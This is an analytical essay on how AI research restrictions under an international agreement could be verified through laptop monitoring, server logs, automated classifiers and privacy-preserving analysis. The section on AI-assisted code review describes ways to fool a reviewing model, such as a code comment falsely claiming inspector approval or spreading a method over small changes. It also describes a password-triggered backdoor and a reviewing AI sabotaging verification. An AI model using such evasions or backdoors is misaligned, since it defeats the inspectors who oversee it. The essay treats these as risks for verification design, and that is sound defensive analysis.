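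The case is good evidence that a large AI company can quickly put intrusive software on its employees' computers, but it provides no evidence that anyone could find restricted research in the results, because Meta never looked for any. Some of Meta's privacy measures would also conflict with verification. A 30-minute pause lets an employee book a medical appointment in private, but an inspector could not tell that pause from one that hid an experiment. Separating records from names would make it hard to ask the right person about a suspicious result.

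The exposure is more directly relevant because it required no outside attacker and occurred at a company with large security teams and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment. A verification authority that collected the same kind of data from several competing companies would hold a more valuable archive, and a similar mistake could reveal one company's research to its rivals.

### Do most AI companies already record screens?

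An AI Frontiers essay arguing for whole-lab inspection claims, without citing evidence, that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation. If that were true, inspectors could simply ask for access to existing recordings. Meta's program fits the essay's description, but Meta had paused it six weeks before the essay appeared on August 5, 2026.

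Reports about other companies describe different practices. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that OpenAI reportedly asked contractors, through the data company Handshake AI, to upload presentations, spreadsheets and other work from their previous jobs. Collecting finished work like this doesn't require recording anyone's computer. In *I Used AI To Surveil Myself At Work*, Ryan and Herschlein interviewed tech workers for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. An Amazon worker said she knew somebody was watching, but only a Meta worker described software that recorded the screen.

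Other AI companies may record screens without announcing it, and Platformer predicted that Meta would not be the last company to record them. But the claim about "most" companies is currently unsupported. An agreement should not assume that the recordings exist, and inspectors who wanted them might have to persuade companies to start a practice that Meta's staff strongly resisted.

### Continuous, sampled and triggered recording

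The amount of data also depends on when the software records. Continuous recording produces a complete history, which inspectors could search if they learned about a new prohibited method, and it makes interruptions easier to notice. But it also collects the most private material and requires the most storage, and Meta's experience suggests that continuous screen and keystroke data can strain an ordinary home internet connection.

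Sampling would reduce these costs. Suppose the software has a 1-in-20 chance of recording each working day, and a prohibited project occupies a researcher for 60 working days. If every one of those days produces evidence, the chance of recording at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. For a violation that takes a single day, the chance is only 5%. Sampling is therefore better suited to detecting prohibited research, which usually takes weeks or months, than file theft, which may take only a few minutes. These figures are only the chances of recording evidence, which someone would still have to recognize.

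With triggered recording, the software collects basic data all the time and adds more when a set condition is met. A verification authority might, for example, collect only event metadata until a researcher without an approved training project submitted a large job, then also collect her code and documents. Most employees would give up much less privacy this way. But the software would have no detailed record of what happened before the trigger, and it would miss any violation that nobody had thought to write a trigger for.

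These methods work better together. The authority could record code changes and experiment submissions continuously, use triggers for more personal material, and examine a small random sample of everything else. The sample would help the authority estimate how many violations the triggers were missing. This combination is inferred from how other monitoring systems work, and Scher did not propose it.

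### Where an experiment leaves traces

A laptop is only one of the machines involved in AI research. Suppose the researcher with the training script suspects that a model would learn just as much from half the computation if it received its training examples in a different order. At a typical AI company, her work would leave traces in roughly these places:

| Stage | On the laptop | On servers or compute clusters |
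|---|---|---|
| Forming the idea | Perhaps a note, a web search or a question to an AI assistant | The assistant's transcript, if the service keeps one |
| Writing the first code | Edited files and commands, if she works locally | The repository's history, and the files themselves if she works on a remote machine |
| Running a small test | Program activity, if the laptop runs the test | Settings, job log and results, if a server runs it |
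| Running a larger test | The command or web form that submits the job | Code version, number of chips, running time, power use and saved copies of the model |
| Reading the results | A browser window with charts | The measurements behind the charts |
| Deciding what to do next | Draft reports and messages | Shared documents, meeting notes and changes to the company's main training code |

The laptop is most informative at the beginning and end of the project, when the researcher is explaining the idea to herself or to other people. During the larger test, it may contain little more than the one-line command that starts the job. If she writes her code on a remote machine, as many researchers do, the laptop might have only a record of the connection and whatever appeared on the screen. Software that covered only laptops would therefore miss most of the technical evidence.

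Companies probably keep the server records already. According to AI Frontiers, they constantly save logs of experiments and jobs to track computing use and archive their progress. The essay gives no source for this either, but it is more believable than the claim about screens, because a company with scarce chips needs to know who is using them. Another mechanism in Scher's catalog would require high-risk organizations to keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs, and to hand over selected ones on request. He thinks companies would find this more acceptable than resident auditors, but that it would provide weaker evidence.

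Scher also suggests that classifiers could examine a chip's power use, its memory traffic and the organization using it. He expects this to work for simple questions, such as whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one. Most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to check, since a chip might draw the same power whether it trains on a researcher's new ordering of examples or the old one.

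Laptop data would still help inspectors understand the purpose of an experiment, and they could compare it with the server records. If a large job ran on the cluster and none of the enrolled laptops had any related activity, someone might have used an unregistered device, or an AI agent might have submitted the job. If a researcher's messages discussed results from an experiment missing from the cluster's records, she might have run it somewhere else. Both could have innocent explanations, but an employer that wanted to hide a project would have to falsify two sets of records and keep them consistent.

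### When AI agents do much of the work

When researchers use AI agents, their keystrokes capture less of the work. A researcher might type two sentences in the evening and leave an agent to write the code, submit the tests, read the results and try again overnight. Her keystrokes would contain only the instruction, and nearly everything else would be in the agent's transcript and the server logs.

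Some agents never run on the researcher's laptop. Canale and Soulis give the example of GitHub's cloud coding agent, which edits files and runs tests on remote machines. They leave such agents out of their study of unsanctioned AI because there is nothing on the laptop to detect.

In most runs of a small trial, the detector that Canale and Soulis built found every agent running on the laptop itself. It identifies the remote service and checks whether a program also runs commands, how the user has configured it, what software is installed on the computer, and which programs Windows has recorded as having run. It shows the user a notice that she must acknowledge, but it does not block the agent or read anyone's content.

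The detector's main weakness was timing. Several language-model services share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the detector could identify these services only while Windows still stored their names, which was for one to five minutes. An hourly scan can easily come too late. In the trial, the detector caught an agent that worked on and off in about one scan in three. At that rate, the chance that eight hourly scans would all miss the agent is about 4% if the scans are independent, which they may not be. The detector also missed some agents altogether, including very short-lived ones. Each scan took only about 154 milliseconds, so more frequent scans might help with little extra load on the computer.

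Companies may not know how many agents their staff already use. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's finding that 43% of nearly 10,000 developer environments ran at least two AI coding tools. The vendor sells products that address this problem, so its figure deserves some caution. Canale and Soulis also cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing when they used AI.

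At a declared AI company, however, finding an agent would rarely matter in itself, because nearly everyone would be allowed to use one. Inspectors would need to know what the agent had worked on and who had given it the task. An agreement could require companies to run agents only through services that save their transcripts, although nobody seems to have proposed this in detail. Scher makes a similar proposal, to run classifiers on AI models' prompts and outputs. He notes that many companies already screen for prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to inspectors that the screening covered everything would be much harder. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored almost all of the relevant clusters.

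Scher observes that sufficiently capable AI systems would also remove the need for human experts. Someone with such a system and enough chips could continue prohibited research without employing anyone who had a monitored laptop.

### What the software could not cover

The client would miss activity on personal devices, on machines left off the employer's inventory and at covert sites. It would also miss most conversation. If two researchers worked out an idea over lunch, their laptops would have no trace of it until one of them wrote something down. Recording speech would fill part of this gap, but it would be far more intrusive than anything in Scher's proposal.

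These gaps are more serious if researchers have access to unmonitored computing power. If every experiment had to run on a monitored cluster, inspectors could eventually examine the test of an idea that researchers had discussed only at lunch. Researchers who could run experiments elsewhere might complete a whole project without leaving anything on a work device. Secret data centers, which Scher considers the hardest problem, could run experiments and also host AI models that work through research ideas and write the code.

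Some research needs little computing power. Peter Barnett's figure of eight H100s for around half of the innovations he studied corresponds to about 10²¹ FLOP in total, Scher reports. That is a tenth of the threshold at which the draft treaty would begin to require approval and monitoring. At the speed the treaty assumes, eight H100s would perform 10²¹ operations in about a day and a half. At the treaty's estimated chip prices, the eight chips would cost around $250,000, which is too much for most households, but a small company could easily afford them.

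Barnett's finding is a reason to look for evidence in researchers' code, documents and messages as well as in data centers. But people with access to a small cluster outside the system might run the same experiments without creating any of that evidence at work.

The finding is also limited to innovations that appeared in two models, and around half of those required more computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations changed with the scale of training. That supports his point that researchers must eventually run larger tests, which inspectors could notice more easily.

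### Controlled workplaces and their costs

For states that consider monitoring software insufficient, Scher's controlled work environments could be Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the secured rooms where US officials handle highly classified intelligence. Every work device inside would run the monitoring client.

Keeping personal devices out of the room would make it harder for a researcher to use an unregistered one during the working day. Badge records would help inspectors interpret her laptop data. For example, if her account submitted an experiment when she was not in the building, they could ask whether an agent or another person had submitted it. But the room would not prevent her from thinking about her research at home or working at another site after hours. It would also protect little against a dishonest employer unless inspectors controlled the entrance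 and the badge system, because the employer could build a second room and leave it out of the records.

Scher does not estimate the burdens on companies and researchers, but some are easy to predict from how classified workplaces operate. Companies would have to build or convert the rooms and pay people to guard them. Researchers could not work from home, and their families could not reach them directly by phone. AI research depends heavily on public papers and open-source software, so companies would need either a monitored internet connection or a slow process for bringing material inside. Some researchers would probably leave for other fields, including people who had never intended to break the rules.

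AI companies might accept some of these costs to protect their research secrets, which AI Frontiers argues are easy to steal, in part because employees change jobs often and discuss breakthroughs on company chat. Secured rooms could help keep those secrets from spies, as well as discouraging prohibited research. The expense would still be hard to justify for all the tens of thousands of people an agreement might cover. It would be more reasonable for the few hundred whom many in the field consider critical to frontier development, if the authorities could agree on who they were.

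## How automated analysis would tell restricted from permitted research

Even a narrow set of records would be too large for inspectors to read. If each of 20,000 researchers produced ten code changes or experiments a week, inspectors would have to judge 200,000 items a week. Nobody seems to have published a design for automating this work, but the steps might resemble those used by content filters on AI services and corporate systems for detecting insider threats.

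### From a written rule to a verdict

The verification authority would start from the text of the agreement, such as the draft treaty's restriction on better training methods for general-purpose systems. For a model to apply that restriction consistently, the authority would have to define "better" and "general-purpose". It would do this by sorting research into categories, such as new training methods, routine maintenance and work on a specific application, and giving examples of each. The most useful examples would be borderline cases on which two careful readers might disagree.

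Some rules are easier for software to enforce than others. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider classifiers that screen AI models' inputs and outputs. They expect a ban on all cybersecurity content to be easier to enforce than a ban on content used for offensive cyber operations, because the narrower ban requires a more sophisticated classifier. Similarly, software could enforce "no changes to the training code of language models" more reliably than "no research that advances the frontier", but the simpler rule would also forbid ordinary bug fixes.

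The software would then group telemetry into units of work, because one saved file is usually too little to judge and a year of someone's activity is too much. Anthropic treats each session with its coding assistant, Claude Code, as a unit and assigns it to one of nine categories based on its main purpose. For a research agreement, an experiment might be a better unit. It would combine the code change, the computing job that tested it, the results and any messages about it, even if they came from different machines on different days.

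Software can miss a violation if it groups activity poorly. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates an employee who copies files, compresses them and moves the archive to a cloud folder over several days. Software that examines one week at a time and requires two suspicious signals could dismiss each step. All ten language models that Flynt tested reconstructed the sequence, but only after the software had singled out the employee and supplied his full timeline. A months-long research project would be even easier to split into harmless-looking pieces.

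Next, a model would compare each unit with the categories and return a verdict and a confidence level. Scher and Thiergart suggest an output as short as "permitted" or "not permitted", which would leave little room for trade secrets to leak. Units confidently judged "permitted" would need no further review. Uncertain or serious cases would be reviewed further, perhaps by another model with more context and then by a person. The threshold for further review should depend on the stakes, since an uncertain verdict on an experiment using thousands of chips deserves more attention than one on a ten-minute test.

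### One code change with two possible purposes

The researcher described earlier, who hopes to halve the computation for training by reordering the examples, might change only forty lines of code. Her change replaces a function that shuffles the examples with one that sorts them from easy to hard. If her company has permission to train a model that reads chest X-rays, and she hopes to reduce the computation for that training, the draft treaty would allow her work because medical diagnosis is a specific application.

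The same forty lines that reduce the computation needed to train the X-ray model might do the same for a general-purpose chatbot. If the agreement capped the computation for training, the company could use the computation it saved to train the chatbot for longer, and might achieve a prohibited capability gain without exceeding the cap.

A classifier could not distinguish these uses by the code change alone, and the change's location in the codebase might not help, because many teams may share the code that loads training data. Even her messages and the record of the computing job could mislead it. She might honestly intend the change for X-rays, and six weeks later a colleague might switch it on for the chatbot by editing one line of a settings file, which would look trivial to anyone who didn't know what the setting did.

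Scher similarly says of reviewing research plans in advance that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. Small tests don't resolve this difficulty, because the benefit of some innovations depends on the scale of training. Sorting the examples might help the X-ray model only a little and a much larger chatbot a great deal, or the reverse.

The authority could avoid judging a method's purpose by restricting any general method for cheaper training, whatever the product. This would make the classifier's task easier, but the X-ray team would lose a legitimate improvement. Alternatively, the authority could let the team use the method and check whether it later appeared in a general-purpose model. Another of Scher's mechanisms would help with this, by having reviewers check the code for training runs on monitored clusters to confirm that every method was either already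 known or irrelevant to frontier AI. They would not need to guess what a researcher had intended months earlier, but they would find out about the method only when someone tried to use it on a monitored cluster.

### AI-assisted code review

Code review is the most developed version of automated analysis in Scher's catalog. Under his proposal, an AI system would screen all production and research code at high-risk organizations, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents. It would return only findings relevant to compliance. In his example, the finding is that some code implements a novel training algorithm and is therefore restricted research. The inspector would not see the algorithm itself.

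Programmers already use automated tools to find bugs and security flaws, including AI reviewers such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot. Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them to detect violations. That seems plausible for the basic task of reading a code change and commenting on it. But a bug usually makes a program behave differently from what its author wanted, whereas prohibited research code may work exactly as intended. To detect it, the tool would have to recognize that a method is new and judge what it could be used for.

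One of the two main difficulties Scher sees is proving to outside inspectors that the right review happened every time it should have. A dishonest company could submit harmless code for review and run different code, or leave a project out entirely. Inspectors would need to match every computing job to a review of the exact code it ran.

The other difficulty is making sure that the reviewing AI has the relevant skills, resists manipulation and isn't trying to sabotage the verification. A researcher could try to manipulate it simply by writing in a code comment that an inspector has already approved the file. A more careful researcher could spread a new method over twenty small changes, or describe it in the terms used for an old one. Scher and Thiergart would hide the classifier and its verdicts from the monitored country, so that violators could not keep revising their code until it passed.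 Honest researchers would then have trouble finding out why the system had flagged them.

The reviewing model or its developer could sabotage the review. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could train a model to obey international agreements but add a secret exception that a password triggers. The same method could make a reviewing AI approve any file containing the password. They also note that models capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy enough to do it. This is a problem for code review because a model able to recognize a new frontier method might also be able to help develop one.

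In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI systems able to process sensitive work and release only a harmless result might take one to four years to develop. They considered the idea moderately feasible and said it would require better resistance to manipulation.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Accurate software can still produce mostly false flags when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 20,000 monitored researchers do restricted work in a given week. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 18 correct flags and about 200 false ones. If a second, independent review keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 16 correct flags and 10 false ones remain. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for restricted research.

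| Stage | Researchers doing restricted work | Other researchers | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 20 | 19,980 | Not applicable |
| Flagged by the classifier | 18 | About 200 | 18 ÷ 218, or about 8% |
| Still flagged after the second review | About 16 | About 10 | 16.2 ÷ 26.2, or about 62% |

Suppose 20 of 20,000 people are doing restricted research, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 18 people correctly and about 200 wrongly. About eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the people it examines, because the innocent group is so much larger. For half of the initial flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent person in 1,000.

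The second review makes the system much more useful, although it misses about two more of the 20 violators. It would also have to examine 218 people every week, which would occupy about 22 human reviewers full time if each case took half a day.

If each week's errors are independent, a 1% weekly false-positive rate gives an innocent researcher about a 41% chance (1 − 0.99⁵²) of being flagged at least once in a year. The second review cuts the weekly rate to 0.05% and the yearly chance to about 2.6%, which would still leave around 500 innocent people a year flagged after both stages.

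A classifier that raises fewer false alarms but misses more violators might be a better choice. Scher and Thiergart argue that classifiers screening the use of AI models could tolerate many misses, because a serious violation would probably need many queries and finding even one would have significant consequences. The same reasoning applies to research that takes months. Suppose a classifier catches 20% of violators each week and wrongly flags 0.05% of other researchers. Over a 12-week project, it would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of flagging a given violator at least once. Each week, without a second review, it would produce about four correct flags and ten false ones.

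### When the errors are correlated

These yearly and 12-week figures assume that a classifier's mistakes are independent from week to week, which they probably wouldn't be. A legitimate project that resembles restricted work one week will resemble it the next. In the extreme case, the classifier would flag the same 200 innocent people every week. The share of innocent researchers flagged in a year would then be 1%, not 41%, but each of them could face 52 reviews. Likewise, if the classifier misses a violator's work once, it might miss it throughout the project, and waiting longer would not help.

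Reviewers' errors can also be correlated. An obvious choice for the second review is a different language model, or a panel of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, the majority answer among 100 people counted as correct.

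Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between pairs of models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The effective number of independent judges is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation, which gives 2.18 for the panel of nine models. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

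Other tests also found that models share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models comparing pairs of AI responses had an average error correlation of 0.206 and together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using models from different families did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The judgments of the two most capable models available might therefore be less independent than an inspector would expect.

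Even a second check by a different type of software may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a model designed for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, so using both in sequence brought only small gains.

These correlations would greatly change the example's results. If two reviewers wrongly flag innocent people at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both flag the same innocent person is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). In the example, *p* is 1% and *q* is 5%. With no correlation, the second reviewer keeps 5% of the false flags, as in the table. With a correlation of 0.206, it keeps about half of them, and only about 14% of the remaining flags are correct. At 0.391, it keeps about 90%, and the share of correct flags falls back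 to near 8%, so the second review achieves almost nothing. The correlations come from other tasks, so these results show how sensitive the example is to correlated errors but do not predict how a real system would perform.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers with different designs can make different mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into astrophysics papers and compared which ones several AI reviewing systems caught. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. On errors in citations and numbers, one pair of systems agreed hardly more than chance would predict. This test is closer to judging research than comparing sentences is. However, it did not measure whether the systems raised the same false alarms, which matters most for the second review.

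The best way to reduce correlated errors may be to give the second reviewer different evidence. If the classifier flagged the X-ray researcher because of her code, another model reading the same code might easily agree. A reviewer who had the project's approval and the record of which model she trained would have a better chance of clearing her. This is an inference from how the errors arise. If the employer were dishonest, inspectors would need to get those records from someone else.

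### Insider-threat detection on synthetic data

No test data exists for restricted research, so the closest long-running evidence comes from software that looks for disloyal employees. Much of the research on this software uses the CERT datasets, which contain artificial records of logins, emails, file access and web browsing at an imaginary company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version r4.2 covers 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million activities between January 2010 and June 2011. Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities for 70 of the employees. A larger version, r5.2, has 2,000 employees, 99 of them with inserted abnormal activity.

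These figures make detection look easier than it would be under an agreement. In r4.2, 7% of employees are insiders, whereas only 0.1% of the 20,000 researchers in the worked example are violators. If a classifier caught 90% of violators and wrongly flagged 1% of other people, 87% of its flags would be correct at the imaginary company, but only 8% would be correct among the researchers.

The imaginary employees are also too predictable. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a study of Google's detection system, notes that CERT's creators generated normal activity by random sampling. Real employees behave in more varied ways, so tests on CERT may underestimate false alarms. Flynt cites a comparison in which existing methods averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer synthetic dataset in which AI agents play the employees. F1 combines the share of insiders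 found with the share of accusations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

Even on CERT, false alarms can be a burden. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports a system that combines evidence from behavior, email and sequences of events. On r4.2 it raised about 6 false alarms a day, compared with about 80 under simpler rules, and its F1 score for identifying insiders was 0.675. A stricter baseline raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost no insiders (F1 score 0.031). The study wrongly describes CERT as a real company's data, and its results are not evidence of performance in an actual workplace. If false alarms grew in proportion to staff, six a day at a company of 1,000 would become more than 120 a day among 20,000 researchers.

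### A field test at Google

Facade is much better evidence, because Google has used it since 2018 and tested it on its own workforce of more than 100,000. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that if a company records 10 million events a day, even a 0.1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alerts a day.

The system looks for mismatches between people and the things they access. It represents a person by facts such as her team, meetings and code reviews, and a document by the people who have opened it before. A neural network learns from a year of ordinary activity which people usually open which documents. It also trains on artificial mismatches, which pair people with documents they have no real connection to. The system gives a high score to an employee who opens a file that nobody like her normally opens.

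For the test, 15 Google employees played insiders and searched for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of their four possible targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Facade ranked employees every day by how unusual their past week had been. If analysts had investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would have found three or four of the 15 insiders. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that analysts would recognize every insider they investigated, so the real number might be lower.

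This is impressive for so few investigations at such a large company, and it supports accepting misses to keep false alarms low. Facade's approach would work well for detecting one violation, a researcher collecting secrets from projects she does not belong to, but poorly for most prohibited research. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade cannot detect malicious actions that look like a person's everyday work, and a researcher running a prohibited experiment would mostly open her own team's files.

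Two features of Facade's design would cause further problems if the employer were the violator. Facade discards an unusual event when several people with similar colleagues do similar things, on the assumption that they share a legitimate business reason. Like other behavior analytics, it would therefore miss a whole team assigned to a prohibited project. Facade also relies on past activity having been almost entirely innocent. When Kantchelian and colleagues added copies of the insiders' actions to the training data, the system still worked with a few copies but did worse than random guessing with 256 or more. Before an agreement took effect, frontier research would have been the monitored researchers' ordinary, legal work, so a system trained on that history would learn to treat it as normal.

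Facade also does not cover AI agents, because it depends on meetings, managers and other signs of human working life. Judging agents' transcripts would require software that can interpret text.

### Language models reading work records

Language models could, in principle, judge what someone is doing, not just whether it is unusual. Flynt's benchmark tests this on office records from 51 simulated days, including chat messages, logins, emails and file transfers. 96.4% of the records are harmless. The models first chose which employees to investigate, then read those employees' full records and gave a verdict. The scores cover two insiders, one disgruntled and one malicious.

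All ten models identified both insiders. On records from before the insiders had done anything wrong, eight models each flagged one of 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. Llama's final verdicts were still as accurate as those of seven other models, because a later stage cleared most of the innocent employees Llama had flagged. A verification authority that tested only the final verdicts would overlook the burden of these early false flags.

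Eight of the ten models also flagged the same innocent employee, Chris. In the simulation, the malicious employee phoned Chris and then logged in to his account. The eight models identified the connection but treated the strange login as evidence against Chris. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 did not flag him, because the login came from an unfamiliar device while his own normal sessions continued. A panel of the other eight would have flagged him unanimously. Researchers could be wrongly flagged in the same way if an AI agent or a colleague used their accounts for a prohibited experiment.

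The benchmark is small, with one imaginary company and very few insiders, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Its records also include helpful fields that real logs would rarely have, such as ones that mark an unusual device or link a file transfer to an earlier step. The result applies best to questions about who did something and when, which inspectors would certainly need to answer. It applies less well to deciding whether an action is a violation, because stealing files clearly is one, while the forty-line change might be legal for one model and illegal for another.

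Anthropic's nine categories are more relevant because they describe what people are trying to do with code. They show how people use a product in general, and some mistakes about individual sessions may cancel out in such statistics. But an inspector would need the classification to be right for a particular researcher. To measure how often it was right, the authority would first need experts to label a set of real code changes as restricted or permitted, and the experts might disagree about many of them.

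## How analysis could answer inspectors without exposing the work

A classifier has to process a researcher's code and messages, but inspectors may need to see only the result. Scher does not say where the analysis would run or who would control the machine. Those choices affect who could read the records and who could tamper with the result.

### Who needs protection from whom

Researchers need protection from their employer, which could search the records for people looking for another job or talking to a union. They also need protection from inspectors, because a foreign inspector who learned about a researcher's debts or illness could tell an intelligence service, which might use the information to recruit or blackmail her.

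The host organization needs to keep its methods from rivals. An inspector who inspected several AI companies would learn which ideas each had tried and abandoned, and might later take a job at one of those companies. Even a short finding, such as that a company was getting good results from reordering its training examples, could help a rival decide what to research.

Governments have secrets at stake too, because AI companies work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that future treaties might have to cover even very sensitive uses of AI. They describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the evidence that would prove a state's compliance might also make that state less secure.

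Inspectors also need to know that the host has not altered the answer, and they may want to keep the classifier secret from violators. A system that hid everything from inspectors would protect dishonest companies as much as honest ones.

### Four places to run the analysis

Nobody seems to have compared the places where device-monitoring analysis could run. The four arrangements below adapt existing systems and proposals for verifying compliance with other AI rules.

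The analysis could run on the researcher's own laptop. The monitoring client would keep a few days of records in an encrypted file, and a small model would sort them into categories. The client would send inspectors the category and confidence level of anything suspicious, then delete the rest. This would leave no central archive to steal. But a model small enough for a laptop would probably judge research less well than a large one, and it would not have the computing cluster's records of the experiment. The host would also have a copy of the classifier, which it could use to practice evading detection.

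Apple designed a similar system in 2021 to detect known images of child sexual abuse. An iPhone would compare each photo with a list of known images before uploading it, and encryption would prevent Apple from viewing any matches until an account had about 30 of them. Security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

Alternatively, each client could send its records to a server run by the company. Inspectors would submit a question that both sides had approved. The server would run it on the records, and the company would return the answer, perhaps after checking it for trade secrets. The company could use a large model and combine laptop data with its server logs, without its secrets leaving its own systems. However, the company could see everything its staff did, and inspectors would have to trust it to include every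 record and report the true result.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, meant to keep code and data hidden from whoever operates the machine. Both sides would first read and approve the analysis program. The processor would then produce a signed statement of which program it had loaded, called remote attestation. Each client would encrypt its records so that only the approved program could open them. The program would analyze the records, release a result in the agreed format and erase its working data. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing AI models this way so that neither country could access the other's sensitive data.

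Finally, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and secure together. It would rely on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from a piece of data. A commitment does not reveal the data, but changing even one letter of the data would change the string. The host's computers would make a commitment whenever they processed data. Later, the host would send the encrypted data to the neutral data center, which would check it against the commitment, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

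Harack and colleagues designed this arrangement for computations in AI data centers. Extending it to laptops would require monitoring clients to make commitments while people work. Nobody has built the joint facility yet. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things developers still need to build.

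| Where the analysis runs | Who sees raw data | Who sees flags | Who can identify the researcher | What a failure would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's device | The researcher, and the employer if it administers the device | Inspectors, and possibly the employer | The employer, and inspectors if the client sends a name | One device's records, and the classifier itself |
| Host organization's server | The employer | The employer, then inspectors | The employer | The whole company's records, to an intruder or to other staff |
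| Trusted execution environment | Nobody outside the approved program | Whoever the program is set to notify | Whoever holds the key to the names | Everything the program processes, to the machine's operator |
| Jointly controlled facility | Nobody outside the approved program | Inspectors, and the host if the rules allow | Key holders from both sides | Records from several companies, possibly to a foreign government |

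These entries assume that the client sends data only where it should. The arrangements that depend least on the employer's honesty also collect the most data in one place. Meta accidentally exposed its own monitoring records, but those covered only one company's staff.

### One flagged document

Suppose the X-ray researcher writes a two-page memo about sorting training examples from easy to hard. In the last sentence, she predicts that the method will work for any large model. The classifier labels the memo "general training method" with 80% confidence.

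If the analysis runs on the host company's server, the alert goes to the company's compliance office. An employee there opens the memo, sees the researcher's name and asks her manager about it. The company then tells inspectors that it has found one general training method in an approved medical project. The inspectors don't learn her method, but her manager now knows that she has been thinking about work outside her project. If the company secretly wants the method for its chatbot, it could mark the alert as false or delete the memo's last sentence before showing it to anyone.

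When she saved the memo, the client on her device would make a cryptographic commitment to it and send that, with an encrypted copy, to a jointly controlled facility. The classifier would run inside the facility, and inspectors would receive only a case number, the label and the confidence level. The program could then check the case against the list of approved medical projects and the record of which model she trained. If everything matched, it could close the case without anyone reading the memo or learning her name.

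If something did not match, the inspectors could ask to see the document. The company would have to produce the version that matched the commitment, so it could no longer remove the last sentence. But a commitment protects only documents the client has recorded. If she had written the memo on an unregistered laptop, the facility would have nothing to compare it with.

### Anthropic's experience with Clio

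Anthropic already runs a large analysis on its own servers, though of users' conversations with Claude rather than employees' work. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes its four layers of privacy protection. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, again without private details, and another model removes any description that still contains them, so analysts see only what remains.

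Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analyzing the 200,000 items in the earlier example would cost about $100 a week, though research files are often much longer than chats.

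Clio's privacy protections work because Anthropic is usually looking for patterns among many people. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove a behavior is absent. To catch people who break its rules, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check and links the results to accounts. Only a few authorized staff can see these results. Inspectors looking for one prohibited project would have to give up the same protections.

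Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received only categories and percentages. The groups were free to publish unflattering findings. This is probably the closest precedent for letting outsiders query an AI company's private records, but Anthropic found the process slow and labor-intensive.

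Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing is wrong. Badly worded questions were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Inspectors who asked "Which restricted method does this work most resemble?" could produce thousands of suspects in the same way, so they would need to allow the answer "none".

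Anthropic's staff also checked every group description before releasing it, and removed or redacted fewer than 5% in each study. They withheld descriptions of how users had evaded the company's safeguards. Withholding these is sensible when sharing data with academics, but inspectors could not accept it from a company they were investigating, because they might need the evidence of evasion.

Evidence on Clio's privacy is mixed. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not. But they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because its description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

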